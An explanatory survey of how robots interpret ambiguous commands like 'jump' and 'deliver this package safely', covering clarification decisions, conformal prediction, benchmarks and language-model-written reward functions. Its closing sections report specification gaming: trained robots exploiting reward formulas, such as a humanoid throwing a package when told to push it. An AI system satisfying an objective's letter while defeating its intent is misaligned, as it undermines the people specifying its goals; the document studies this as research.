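# Specifying ambiguous robot commands through iterative human feedback

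## What "jump" and "deliver this package safely" leave unsaid

People can now direct many robots by speaking or typing a request in ordinary language, which software turns into movement. The request as first worded is a *command*, and it seldom settles what the robot should do. One remedy is iterative human feedback, in which the robot tries something, people watch and judge the result, and someone revises the instruction, or the goal that engineers derived from it, before the robot tries again. The problem also belongs to linguistics and the philosophy of language, where scholars studied unclear requests long before any machine could act on one.

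A person who tells a four-legged robot to "jump" gives no height or direction, so the robot could go straight up, forward, or over whatever is in front of it. The person may want one jump, or may expect the robot to keep jumping until someone stops it. The robot could push off with all four legs or only the hind pair. It may need to land on its feet and stand still, or it may be acceptable for it to stumble and recover.

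"Deliver this package safely" leaves more open than "jump" does. The speaker may want the package handed to a particular person, or may accept leaving it with a neighbour or on a doorstep. It could hold glassware that has to stay upright, or a jumper that would survive a fall. The robot shares pavements and corridors with bystanders, but the command doesn't specify how much distance to keep or how fast to pass them. Every precaution also takes time, so at some point the sender would prefer a less careful robot that gets the package there.

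### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) complain that several studies treat ambiguity and uncertainty as the same thing, and that researchers often overlook vagueness. They call a command *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct interpretations. For example, "pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples. A command is *vague* when a concept in it has no sharp boundary. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because there is no exact point at which the cleaning becomes thorough.

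Their third term, uncertainty, covers information the robot lacks. A robot that cannot see the toy car under the table can find out whether it is there by moving to a better viewpoint, so the speaker doesn't need to reword the command. *Underspecification*, where a command leaves out conditions the speaker cares about, is a more useful third category for someone trying to repair a command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of ordering filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked. A diner who gets it raw will protest "that's not what I meant", but a customer at the butcher's won't, even though the words mean the same thing in both places. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, give a similar example for robots, "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away", which doesn't say where to put them.

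The distinctions matter because ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification need different repairs. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which sense they meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, nobody can settle a vague word's borderline cases that way. A person who declares that "thoroughly" means "no visible crumbs" has made a new rule, and someone else could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. An underspecified command needs an extra condition, so somebody first has to notice that the condition is missing.

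Scholars disagree on where to draw the lines between underspecification, ambiguity and vagueness. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) counts every ambiguous sentence as underspecified, because choosing the right reading requires information from outside the language. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity. Roboticists tend to define ambiguity more practically. In *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks, an instruction is ambiguous if at least one step of planning allows several choices in the current environment and a wrong choice may have undesirable consequences. Ambiguity in this sense depends on the scene, so "put the cup on the kitchen table" is clear if the kitchen has one cup but ambiguous if it has two.

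By that standard, "jump" is mainly ambiguous. It could mean jumping up or forward, once or repeatedly. Each of these is a distinct *reading*, an interpretation of the command precise enough to distinguish obedient from disobedient behaviour. The robot has to choose one before it jumps, and a perfect leap forward is a failure if the speaker wanted a hop on the spot. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) separates referential ambiguity, where the robot cannot tell which objects the speaker means, from execution ambiguity. "Jump" names no object, so its ambiguity is in the execution.

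A strict linguist would say that "jump" has one meaning here and is merely general, just as "human" does not specify anyone's weight. That seems right for height, which varies continuously and which the speaker has not specified. "Jump" is also slightly vague, because a robot whose feet clear the floor by a few millimetres is a borderline case. But the choices of direction and number fall into separate kinds of behaviour, and a robot's designers have to treat them as competing readings even if a linguist would not.

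"Safely" is vague, because no sharp line divides a safe passing distance from an unsafe one. It is also underspecified, because the speaker has not said what is to be safe (the package, the recipient, passers-by, the robot itself) or from what. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (Endo, Honda and Yonetani, 2026) shows how much a single adverb can leave to the listener. A supermarket worker told to "carry this basket to the backroom carefully" has to cope with tactile paving, a queue at the checkout and an aisle still wet from cleaning. A robot can usually cross the wet aisle, but if it is delivering a cup of coffee, it should cross only if there is no way round.

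Endo and colleagues turned such cases into 1,350 simulated route-planning problems in a supermarket, a restaurant and a hospital. One simple planner avoided every trouble spot on the map whenever it could, however long the detour. It chose the right route in only 44% of the problems, and in two thirds of those where the right route had no detour, it took one anyway. It was also unsafe, because when it had to cross a trouble spot, it could not tell a minor nuisance from a serious hazard. In a quarter of the problems that contained a spot no robot should enter, such as one with an infant on the floor, it went through that spot. The researchers' own planner uses a language model to judge whether each spot is worth a detour and which of two spots is worse, and it chose the right route in 79% of the problems. The researchers decided which routes were right by ranking the hazards themselves, which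 is a reasonable way to build a test, but other people might rank them differently.

Some missing details don't need to be specified. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of when robots should act and when they should ask, counts a missing parameter as a source of ambiguity only if it has no safe default. Jump height usually has one, since a small jump in an empty room harms nobody. "Deliver this package safely" is more ambiguous by the study's criteria, which also include an under-specified destination (whose door the package should go to) and an unknown preference (how late it can arrive).

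### Why speakers do not notice the gaps

People give each other commands like these all the time, and this rarely causes problems because they rely on *shared understanding*, the unspoken knowledge and standards that let listeners interpret a command in the same way. Summers Stay (2018), in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, argues that a command in natural language cannot contain all the limits and context needed to carry it out as the speaker intends. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible", and the car might interpret this as permission to drive at 125 mph. Passengers don't think to rule this out because a human driver wouldn't need to be told.

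In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of why it is reasonable to leave things out. He starts from the idea that people in conversation normally cooperate, each contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. Under his maxims of Quantity, which follow from this idea, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Grice compares this with mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. Grice framed his maxims for exchanging information, but he adds that the scheme should extend to directing the actions of others, which is what a command does.

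On this account, a human listener who hears only "jump" infers that an ordinary jump will do, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the height if it mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* calls such implied meaning a "ubiquitous feature of language use" and credits Grice with noting it first. If listeners fill gaps this routinely, that may help explain why speakers, who hear their own commands with the inferences already made, have trouble noticing the gaps.

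Inference sometimes fails, and people have routines for catching the failures. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) call people's shared knowledge and assumptions *common ground*, and the process of adding to it *grounding*. A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it, which completes the contribution. In one example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. They stop checking when both believe that she has understood well enough "for current purposes". That standard depends on the stakes and can differ between the parties. For example, a father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine may go on checking long after the child feels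 sure.

Two points in Clark and Brennan carry over to robots. Speakers try to minimise the work that both sides do together, so they often offer a rough phrase and let the listener help to repair it. A terse command need not be a careless one; it may be the opening half of an exchange that the speaker expects to continue. And people look for positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of complaint. A fitting next move is among the best kinds, and a robot's first try at a jump is a move of that sort. It is weaker evidence than a colleague's nod, though. The colleague probably shares all the other assumptions that never came up, whereas a robot that jumps correctly in an empty room has revealed nothing about what it would do beside a child. (Some robots, and some groups of people, lack the shared understanding altogether, which is a harder case.)

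Experiments suggest that people are also brief when they instruct machines, and that machines handle brief instructions badly. Xu and Wu showed 50 people videos of 15 manipulation tasks and collected 750 written instructions. The average instruction grew only from 9.1 words for one-step tasks to 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps. Over the same range, the share of necessary information that people mentioned in any form fell from 95% to 74%, and the share they named explicitly fell from 89% to 27%. Xu and Wu had asked for instructions to another human, so people might spell out more for a robot. But in a smaller study, *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 participants gave directions to a robot and still left out exact distances and orientations, instead saying things like "now he moved towards my right".

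Xu and Wu then gave robot-control models the same tasks in simulation with different wordings. The best model succeeded 38% of the time when the instruction spelled out every action, object and destination. Describing the objects so that the robot had to find them in the scene lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points. Leaving out the objects and destinations lowered it by 11 points, and stating only the person's purpose ("I want the objects sorted by color") lowered it by 15. Even with full instructions, the robot usually failed at these tasks, so someone who watches a failure cannot assume that the robot misunderstood.

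### The loop

A robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions from moment to moment. It is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movements. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a range of ways to turn words into such movements. At one end, software translates the command into a formal statement, such as a logical formula for "avoid the red room", and a planner works out the steps. At the other, a network maps language and perception almost directly to motion.

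Engineers often train a policy with a *reward function*, a formula or program that scores behaviour. Training adjusts the policy only to raise its score, so any mistake in the formula carries over into the robot's behaviour. For "jump", the function might award points for the height of the robot's body above the floor, but a robot could also earn those points by rearing up on its hind legs. Planners that work from formal statements run the same risk. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on robots whose plans people can verify, warns that a plan can satisfy its specification while carrying out the wrong interpretation of the task.

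Much of the training takes place in *simulation*, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings where the robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking anything. An *attempt*, which roboticists often call a "rollout", is one run of the robot's behaviour that people can watch, in simulation or in the real world.

With these pieces, the feedback loop has five steps:

1. Take the command, and keep the person's exact words, since later revisions may drift away from them.
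2. Choose a first reading. For "jump" this might be: once, straight up, all four feet off the floor, landing upright. Engineers, or a language model working for them, then turn the reading into a reward function or some other goal that the robot can pursue.
3. Make attempts. The robot trains or plans towards that goal and produces behaviour for people to watch, preferably several different examples of it.
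4. Collect judgements. The judges, who may be people or a model standing in for them, say which attempts obey the command better, or what the robot should do differently.
5. Revise in the light of the judgements, and go back to the attempts.

One pass through the loop is a *round*. The loop is intended to narrow the *behavioural gap*, the difference between what the person meant and what the trained robot does.

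What to revise depends on what went wrong. If the robot was attempting the right kind of jump but fell on landing, the policy needs more training and the goal can stay the same. If it has become very good at rearing up on its hind legs, the reward function is wrong, and more training will only reinforce the mistake. Sometimes the command needs to change, from "jump" to "jump forward over the box", because the judges can see from the attempts that they had been picturing different things. People can also change their minds about what they want. Someone who has watched a high, violent jump may decide they prefer a low, tidy one, so a judge who rejects in the third round what they accepted in the first has not necessarily made an error.

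## Choosing between a question and a first attempt

When a command has several readings, the robot can first ask the person which one they meant, or it can act on the most likely one and let the person react. Asking takes the person's time, but an attempt may be wrong, which also wastes time and sometimes breaks a package.

To choose, the robot can compare two average costs. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, C the cost of a wrong attempt and c the cost of a question. A robot that acts at once will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × C on average. A robot that asks pays c and then, if the answer settles the matter, carries out the right reading. (The correct attempt takes the same effort either way, so it cancels out.) The robot should therefore ask when

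(1 − p) × C > c

*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version of the simple rule for language-model assistants and traces the idea to the decision theory of Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). For each possible question, the assistant estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, if it had the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if none is above zero. The simple rule is the special case with one question, a reliable answer and mistakes that are all equally bad. People may decide in a similar way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models human clarification questions in these terms and predicts that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious.

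### The rule applied to both commands

Suppose a robot in simulation receives the command "jump", which could mean one jump straight up (probability 0.5), one jump forward (0.3) or repeated jumping (0.2). A wrong attempt and a question each take a minute of the person's time. Trying the most likely reading first wastes (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 minutes on average, less than the minute a question takes, so the robot should make an attempt. This assumes that a person who sees the wrong jump will say which one they wanted. If they only say "no" and the robot tries the readings in order of probability, the average rises to 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 minutes, which is still less than asking would take.

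The one-minute figure applies only if the robot can already do all three jumps. If it has to train for eight hours before it can show one, a wrong guess wastes 480 minutes, and acting without asking wastes 240 on average. The robot should ask first in that case, even though nothing in the simulation can break.

Suppose a robot told to "deliver this package safely" assigns probability 0.7 to "leave it at the door" and 0.3 to "hand it to the recipient". A wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, because someone has to go back for the package, and a question again takes one minute. Leaving the package at the door would waste 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so the robot should ask. Guessing would save time only if the robot were more than 98% sure that it should leave the package there.

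### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule's main assumption is that the answer is reliable, but people mishear questions, answer carelessly or change their minds. *CAPTURE* (2026), an analysis of assistants that remember their users' preferences, covers this case. For an assistant that always asks and then does as it is told, the total loss is the loss from asking plus the loss from errors in the answers. If the sender's answer is wrong a fraction e of the time, asking about the delivery loses 1 + 60e minutes on average. That stays below 18 minutes until e reaches about 28%, so the robot should ask even a fairly unreliable sender.

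The rule also assumes that all mistakes waste the same amount of time. Suppose that wrongly leaving the package at the door still wastes 60 minutes, but wrongly waiting for the recipient wastes only 5. Waiting then wastes 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 minutes on average, compared with 18 for leaving it at the door, so the robot's best guess is the less likely reading. Asking a question is still worthwhile, but it now saves 2.5 minutes on average instead of 17.

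The burden of a question also varies, and it is high when a robot calls the sender during a meeting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes messages only for length beyond a set number of words. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) penalizes interruption and delay, and cites experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their task.

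*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no informational value if its answer cannot change what the agent believes, what it may do or how good its options are. For example, a robot that can jump to only one height has no reason to ask how high to jump.

### Turning a model's scores into a set of readings

The probabilities have to come from somewhere, usually a language model, and language models are often overconfident. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a guaranteed error rate. Their system, KnowNo, was an early and influential attempt to make a robot ask only when it needs to. It works like this:

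1. A language model reads the command and a list of the objects in view, and writes four possible next steps, A to D. For "place the bowl in the microwave", these might include the plastic bowl and the metal one. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model has to choose a letter. The probability it assigns to each letter is that option's score.
3. Beforehand, the researchers collect a *calibration set*, for example 400 situations in which they know the right option. For each, they calculate 1 minus the score of the right option. The result is high when the model favoured something else.
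4. They sort the 400 results from lowest to highest and pick a cut-off. For an error rate of 15%, it is the 341st, because 85% of 401 rounds up to 341. Say that the 341st result is 0.75.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

The guarantee comes from step 4. If the new situation is drawn from the same source as the other 400, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 positions in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of falling at or below the cut-off, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set. An unlucky calibration set can still give a poor cut-off, so Ren and colleagues made theirs slightly stricter, enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

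With scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three jumps, this robot would keep the first two and ask "up or forward?" Under the simple rule, it would show an attempt instead. The results differ because conformal prediction uses a target error rate but doesn't account for how burdensome questions are or how serious mistakes are. Whoever sets the target has to consider both, and 15% is probably far too strict for a simulated jump.

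The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the language model. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which was oddly biased toward options D and E, the system still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. However, the guarantee only holds on average, so a robot could meet it while misreading every command about glassware, as long as such commands were rare.

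It also covers only the choice of action. In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% for a version that never asked. But the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In a longer task, sorting toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences, the system met its 75% target for correct plans but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

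The guarantee fails if the new situations differ from the calibration set, so one calibrated on 400 kitchen commands would not cover deliveries. It also fails if the person answers wrongly, or if the text description leaves out an object that matters. Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025), for example, trains the language model to produce smaller sets. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested a system on 60 ambiguous surgical requests. The system worked out the missing information in 35, flagged 16 as uncertain, and got 9 wrong, which still seems like too many for surgery.

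### When the robot cannot do what the person wants

A question is no help if the robot can't carry out any of the possible answers. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that distinguishes whether the robot is confident, the command is ambiguous, or the robot is incapable. The robot's policy first proposes ten possible movements. A second network predicts what the camera would see after each one, and a vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words. The model then scores these descriptions against the command, along with the option "none of the above".

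As in KnowNo, conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of options. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person takes over the controls, and the robot trains on the correction.

Getting sensible scores was hard when all ten movements looked alike. In one example, the user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and every proposed movement goes to the right. A model that only picks the best match will choose the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues had the model first list what the person might have meant, including that they might be left-handed, and then score the movements under each possibility. Asking the model to reason step by step before scoring worked less well, because it then found ambiguity almost everywhere.

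The system was tested on a robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins, using 20 ambiguous commands such as "move the cup to a bin". Without calibration, the robot succeeded 50% of the time and did the wrong thing 40% of the time. With calibration and questions, it succeeded 65% of the time, did the wrong thing 10% of the time, and correctly called for help the other 25%. After training on people's corrections, it succeeded 80% of the time but never called for help, and the other 20% were wrong actions. Wrong actions rose from two to four in 20 trials, which could be chance, but they are still worth counting separately from successes after this kind of retraining. The system also relies on accurate predictions and descriptions, and it needs recalibrating after each round of training.

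### Testing whether models know when to ask

*AmbiK*, the kitchen dataset from 2025, tests whether a robot's language model can tell which gaps need a question. It has 1,000 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is clear and the other leaves something out, and the missing detail falls into one of three categories:

- *Preferences* (42% of pairs): "place them in a mixing bowl" when there is a large bowl and a small one. The robot should always ask.
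- *Common sense* (42.5%): "crack two eggs into the blender" when the kitchen has chicken eggs and goose eggs. The robot should usually work it out.
- *Safety* (15.5%): "heat up some water" for tea, when the robot might use the microwave instead of the kettle. It should usually know this too, though an obvious question is more forgivable.

Language models drafted the tasks and three people checked them. The tests covered several methods of deciding when to ask, including KnowNo and LofreeCP, a conformal method that estimates uncertainty by having the model answer repeatedly. The table shows how often the robot asked in each kind of task. Under the dataset's scoring, an ideal robot would ask in 100% of preference tasks and 0% of the others.

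| Method and model | Clear | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| LofreeCP, Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

None of these robots asked more often when the person's preference was at stake. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, since GPT models put nearly all their probability on one option. Overconfidence can't fully explain this, because calibration is supposed to correct for it. Another likely reason is that the researchers' prompts left out KnowNo's option E, so if the right action wasn't among the four listed, no prediction set could include it. On KnowNo's own, simpler tasks, the researchers got a success rate of 79%, close to the original result.

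The newest models with published *AmbiK* scores appear to be GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, which are now old. Newer models have been tested on text requests without a robot. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) measured how many of a request's valid readings a model's response covers. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, covered 50% of the readings at its highest reasoning effort, and covered all of them for only 16% of requests. A model trained specifically for this task covered 82% of the readings, and all of them for 74% of requests. Training therefore seems able to fix the weakness, but a robot that uses an off-the-shelf model may miss the reading the person intended.

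*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. A robot also has to see an ambiguity before it can reason about it. *AmbiK* uses only text, but *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* tests commands in three-dimensional scenes and warns that reasoning cannot make up for an object the robot failed to detect.

### Finding the parts of an instruction that matter

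Unlike the underspecified commands discussed so far, the steps people write out for a robot often include too much detail. *Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who tells a robot to fetch medication, go to room 1201 and hand it to the patient. If the robot meets the patient in the corridor but follows the steps literally, it will go to the empty room before handing over the medication.

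Their method, also called Distill, has five phases. The person describes the task in ordinary language, then builds a list of steps. Software removes any step that a later one implies (the robot can't deliver the medication without picking it up), and the person can put steps back. For each remaining step, the person then says whether they care about the action itself or just its result. Finally, they say which steps have to happen in order.

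Li and Porfirio tried this online with 61 people and a simulated hospital. Thirty of them had to get ibuprofen to a patient and an X-ray file to a doctor, in either order, and the rest made up their own tasks. The software cut the instruction lists by about half in both groups. When the researchers moved the items around the hospital, the final lists for the set task led to plans 29% shorter than the original lists did.

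A shorter list isn't necessarily closer to what the person meant, though. Among people who made up their own tasks, 40% restored at least one step the software had removed. One participant with the set task said the procedure mattered more to them than the end result. The order of steps was also hard to interpret. In the group with the set task, 77% used words like "then", although the task had no required order. Some may just have been listing things, but one explained that the patient's medication should come first.

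Distill can't supply a condition that the person never mentions. Only two of the 61 participants used a conditional such as "if the doctor is there". In *Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression*, a short companion paper, Li and Porfirio (2026) conclude that robots may have to infer such branches, and argue that making the intention clear should be a shared responsibility. For the package, one missing branch is what to do if nobody is home.

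### What people cannot tell the robot in advance

A question only helps with a feature if whoever writes the question has thought of the feature and the person answering has a view on it. A person who is asked whether the robot should jump up or forward can answer at once, but they probably won't mention the noise of the landing, because they have never heard the robot land. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" doesn't solve this, since a person has to know that something is missing before they can choose that option.

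An attempt shows all these features together, whether or not anyone has named them. Direct evidence that this helps is thin. In the *Distill* study, two participants wanted to see how the robot would respond to their request, and one of them wished they could have practised "to see what the robot would actually do". Li and Porfirio are cautious about adding a simulator, because it could take too long when people need to give instructions quickly. But they admit that their software can pass on a user's mistaken step without flagging it, and a person watching the robot carry out that step could notice the mistake.

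This is a gap in the ask-or-act rule, which treats a wrong attempt as pure loss. A wrong attempt can reveal a requirement that no question would have uncovered, and that benefit should count against its cost. Nobody can put a good number on it beforehand, since it depends on features that nobody has thought of yet. It does favour showing something early whenever an attempt is cheap and harmless, even if the sum comes out slightly in favour of a question. (If the robot shows two attempts, the person's choice between them also tells it which reading is more likely.)

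The robot can also ask a question and make a first attempt. For the delivery, it can ask whether to leave the package at the door, then show the sender a simulated trip before setting out. The sender might realise only on seeing the simulation that the quickest route crosses a school playground at break time.

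## Turning the words into a goal the robot can pursue

A reading such as "jump once, straight up, and land upright" is still only a sentence, and somebody has to connect it to the robot's movements. There are four main ways to do this:

- *Reward code*: a language model writes the reward function as a short program, and the robot trains to raise its score.
- *Learned reward model*: people judge attempts, a neural network learns to predict their judgements, and the robot trains to raise the network's score.
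- *Formal rules*: software translates the sentence into logic, then builds a controller that obeys it.
- *Direct model*: a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in camera images and the words of the command, outputs the movements itself, with no separate goal in between.

For someone running the feedback loop, the choice matters most after a bad attempt, when they need something to change.

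| Route | What a person can inspect | What they can change next | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Every term and its weight | Any line of the program | A training run for each version | The robot can practise in simulation, and the simulator measures what matters |
| Learned reward model | Its scores, but not the reasons for them | The judgements it learns from | A large number of judgements | People can recognise good behaviour but can't define it |
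| Formal rules | Every rule and assumption | Any rule or assumption | Experts who describe the robot's sensors and actions in logic | There is a sharp limit that the robot must never cross |
| Direct model | Only the behaviour | The wording, or the training examples | A large set of demonstrations at the start, then little per command | The command resembles ones the model already handles |

### Direct models, formal rules and learned rewards

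A direct model is the quickest to try because a new command needs no new training. But when the robot does the wrong thing, a person has no stated goal to check, so it is hard to tell whether the robot misunderstood a word or carried out the movement badly, a common failure in Xu and Wu's tests. The person can reword the command or, as in the system built by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, take over the controls and add the correction to the training data.

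Formal rules are at the other extreme. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017) translated commands into *temporal logic*, a notation for stating what must be true always, eventually or at the next moment. "Pick up the blue cube with your right hand" became two rules. The first forbids the robot to pick anything up with its right hand if it sees no blue cube or that hand is already full. The second requires the robot to keep picking up cubes, because the task was to sort them as they arrived.

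Software then tries to build a controller that satisfies the rules whatever happens around the robot. If this fails, perhaps because a blue cube might never appear, the software works out an assumption that would make the task possible, and the robot asks the person to confirm it. This helps reveal what the speaker took for granted. The controller is guaranteed to follow only the rules as written, and only if the assumptions are true and the sensors are right. Expressing "safely" in logic requires someone to choose an exact limit, such as never coming within a metre of a person. Formal rules therefore work well for setting a few hard limits on a delivery, but poorly for describing the style of a jump.

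A learned reward model can capture style because judges only have to say which jump looks better, but it needs many of these comparisons. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Masked IRL* that one comparison between two attempts carries at most one bit of information, so learning a single reward function often takes thousands. *MAPL* (2026), a method for legged robots, gets its comparisons from a language model and trains a separate scorer for each objective. Separate scorers should make the result easier to inspect, since engineers can learn more from a low score for stability, for example, than from a low total.

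### Reward code, step by step

Two systems from 2023 established the reward-code route. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, built theirs around a person's comments, while Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built theirs around an automatic search. Both follow roughly the same steps:

1. Engineers give a language model the command and a description of what the simulator can measure, such as the height of the torso and whether each foot touches the floor. *Text2Reward* uses a compact summary written in Python. *Eureka* uses the simulator's own source code, without any reward function it came with.
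2. The model writes a reward function, usually a sum of several terms with a weight on each.
3. The computer runs the program to catch errors. In *Text2Reward*, sending the error messages back to the model cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.
4. The robot trains in simulation to raise the score.
5. A person or a program evaluates the trained robot. The model gets the result, rewrites the function, and the process returns to step 3.

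The first step limits where this works. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that the measurements it needs are often noisy, incomplete or missing outside simulation. Even in simulation, a reward function can't penalise a cracked vase if the simulator doesn't represent the crack.

The two systems differ mainly in the last step. In *Text2Reward*, a person watches a video of the trained robot and comments in ordinary words. Xie and colleagues told a simulated four-legged robot called Ant to lie down, without saying which way up it should be. The user then said that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and the next version of the reward produced what they wanted. When the task was to stack one cube on another, two rounds of comments could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, but they helped less when the first reward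 function was poor. This is thin evidence about ordinary users because the researchers gave the feedback themselves, although they looked only at videos and learning curves, not at the code.

*Eureka* uses a score in place of the viewer. In each round, the language model writes 16 reward functions, a robot trains on each, and the best one goes back to the model with a report on how each of its terms changed during training. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the search five times, which comes to 400 reward functions per task. The best reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Without the term-by-term figures in the report, average scores on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

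However, *Eureka* needs a *fitness function*, a trusted measure of success, to pick the best of the 16, and the benchmark tasks came with one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this requirement a serious limitation, because the system can refine a reward but cannot define what good performance is. Nobody has a fitness function for "jump" as a particular speaker means it, and writing one would require first settling the ambiguity that the loop is meant to settle.

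Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which a person describes in words what the robot did and what it should do differently. They used it to teach a simulated humanoid to run, then showed 20 people videos of the result beside the best result from the fully automatic version. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, even though it ran a bit slower and so would have scored lower on a fitness function based on speed.

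Training takes the most compute, because every new version of the reward needs its own run. Researchers still use *Eureka*'s loop, but on a smaller scale. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) runs it as a baseline with GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidates. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids training by having a language model rewrite the robot's control code after every trial. This takes far less compute and time, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

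*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) suggests keeping the loop simple. It puts 14 published methods into one framework, compares six of them and tests 30 individual design choices. Only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback for the language model and showing it the last few rounds. Extra rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because later revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. If the third version of a reward still produces the wrong kind of jump, adding a new term is likely to help more than adjusting the weights again.

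### Scoring two attempts at a jump

Suppose a two-legged robot tries twice to jump. In attempt A, it lifts its legs, so that both feet are clear of the floor for 0.4 seconds while its torso drops 0.2 metres. In attempt B, it leaps, and its feet are clear for only 0.3 seconds, but its torso rises 0.25 metres. Most people would say only B is a jump.

A reward function that counts the seconds with both feet clear gives A 0.4 and B 0.3, so training on it would favour the wrong behaviour. Adding the torso's rise in metres reverses the order:

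A: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

B: 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55

A person could prompt this change without reading any code, just by saying that the robot's body should go up.

But adding metres to seconds is arbitrary. If each metre of rise earns *w* points instead of one, B wins whenever

0.3 + 0.25*w* > 0.4 − 0.2*w*

which means any *w* above about 0.22. All of these weights agree with the person about A and B, but they disagree about other jumps. Take an attempt C, with the feet clear for 0.4 seconds and the torso up 0.2 metres. At one point per metre, C beats B by 0.6 to 0.55. At three points per metre, B beats C by 1.05 to 1. The person's verdict on A and B doesn't settle which weight is right, and they may never have thought about whether height matters more than time in the air.

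The formula could also multiply the two measurements instead of adding them. This gives −0.08 for A and 0.075 for B, so B still ranks higher. But the two formulas differ if the robot walks up four 15-centimetre steps, raising its torso 0.6 metres while always keeping a foot on the ground. The product is zero, as it should be, because the robot hasn't jumped. The sum is 0.6, which is more than the real jump scored, so a robot trained on the sum might climb stairs when told to jump.

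Any finite set of approved attempts leaves more than one formula that fits, because each judgement rules out only the formulas that contradict it. Another jump on the same flat floor will probably rule out very few. It is more useful to look for a situation where the remaining formulas give different results, such as the staircase, and have people judge what the robot does there.

### Specification gaming

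In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Attempt A is a small example. They attribute the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which is optimising the objective it was given. A better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

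In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) told a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. When trained with rewards from *Eureka*'s method, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The method measured success by where the package ended up, so its feedback didn't distinguish a throw from a push.

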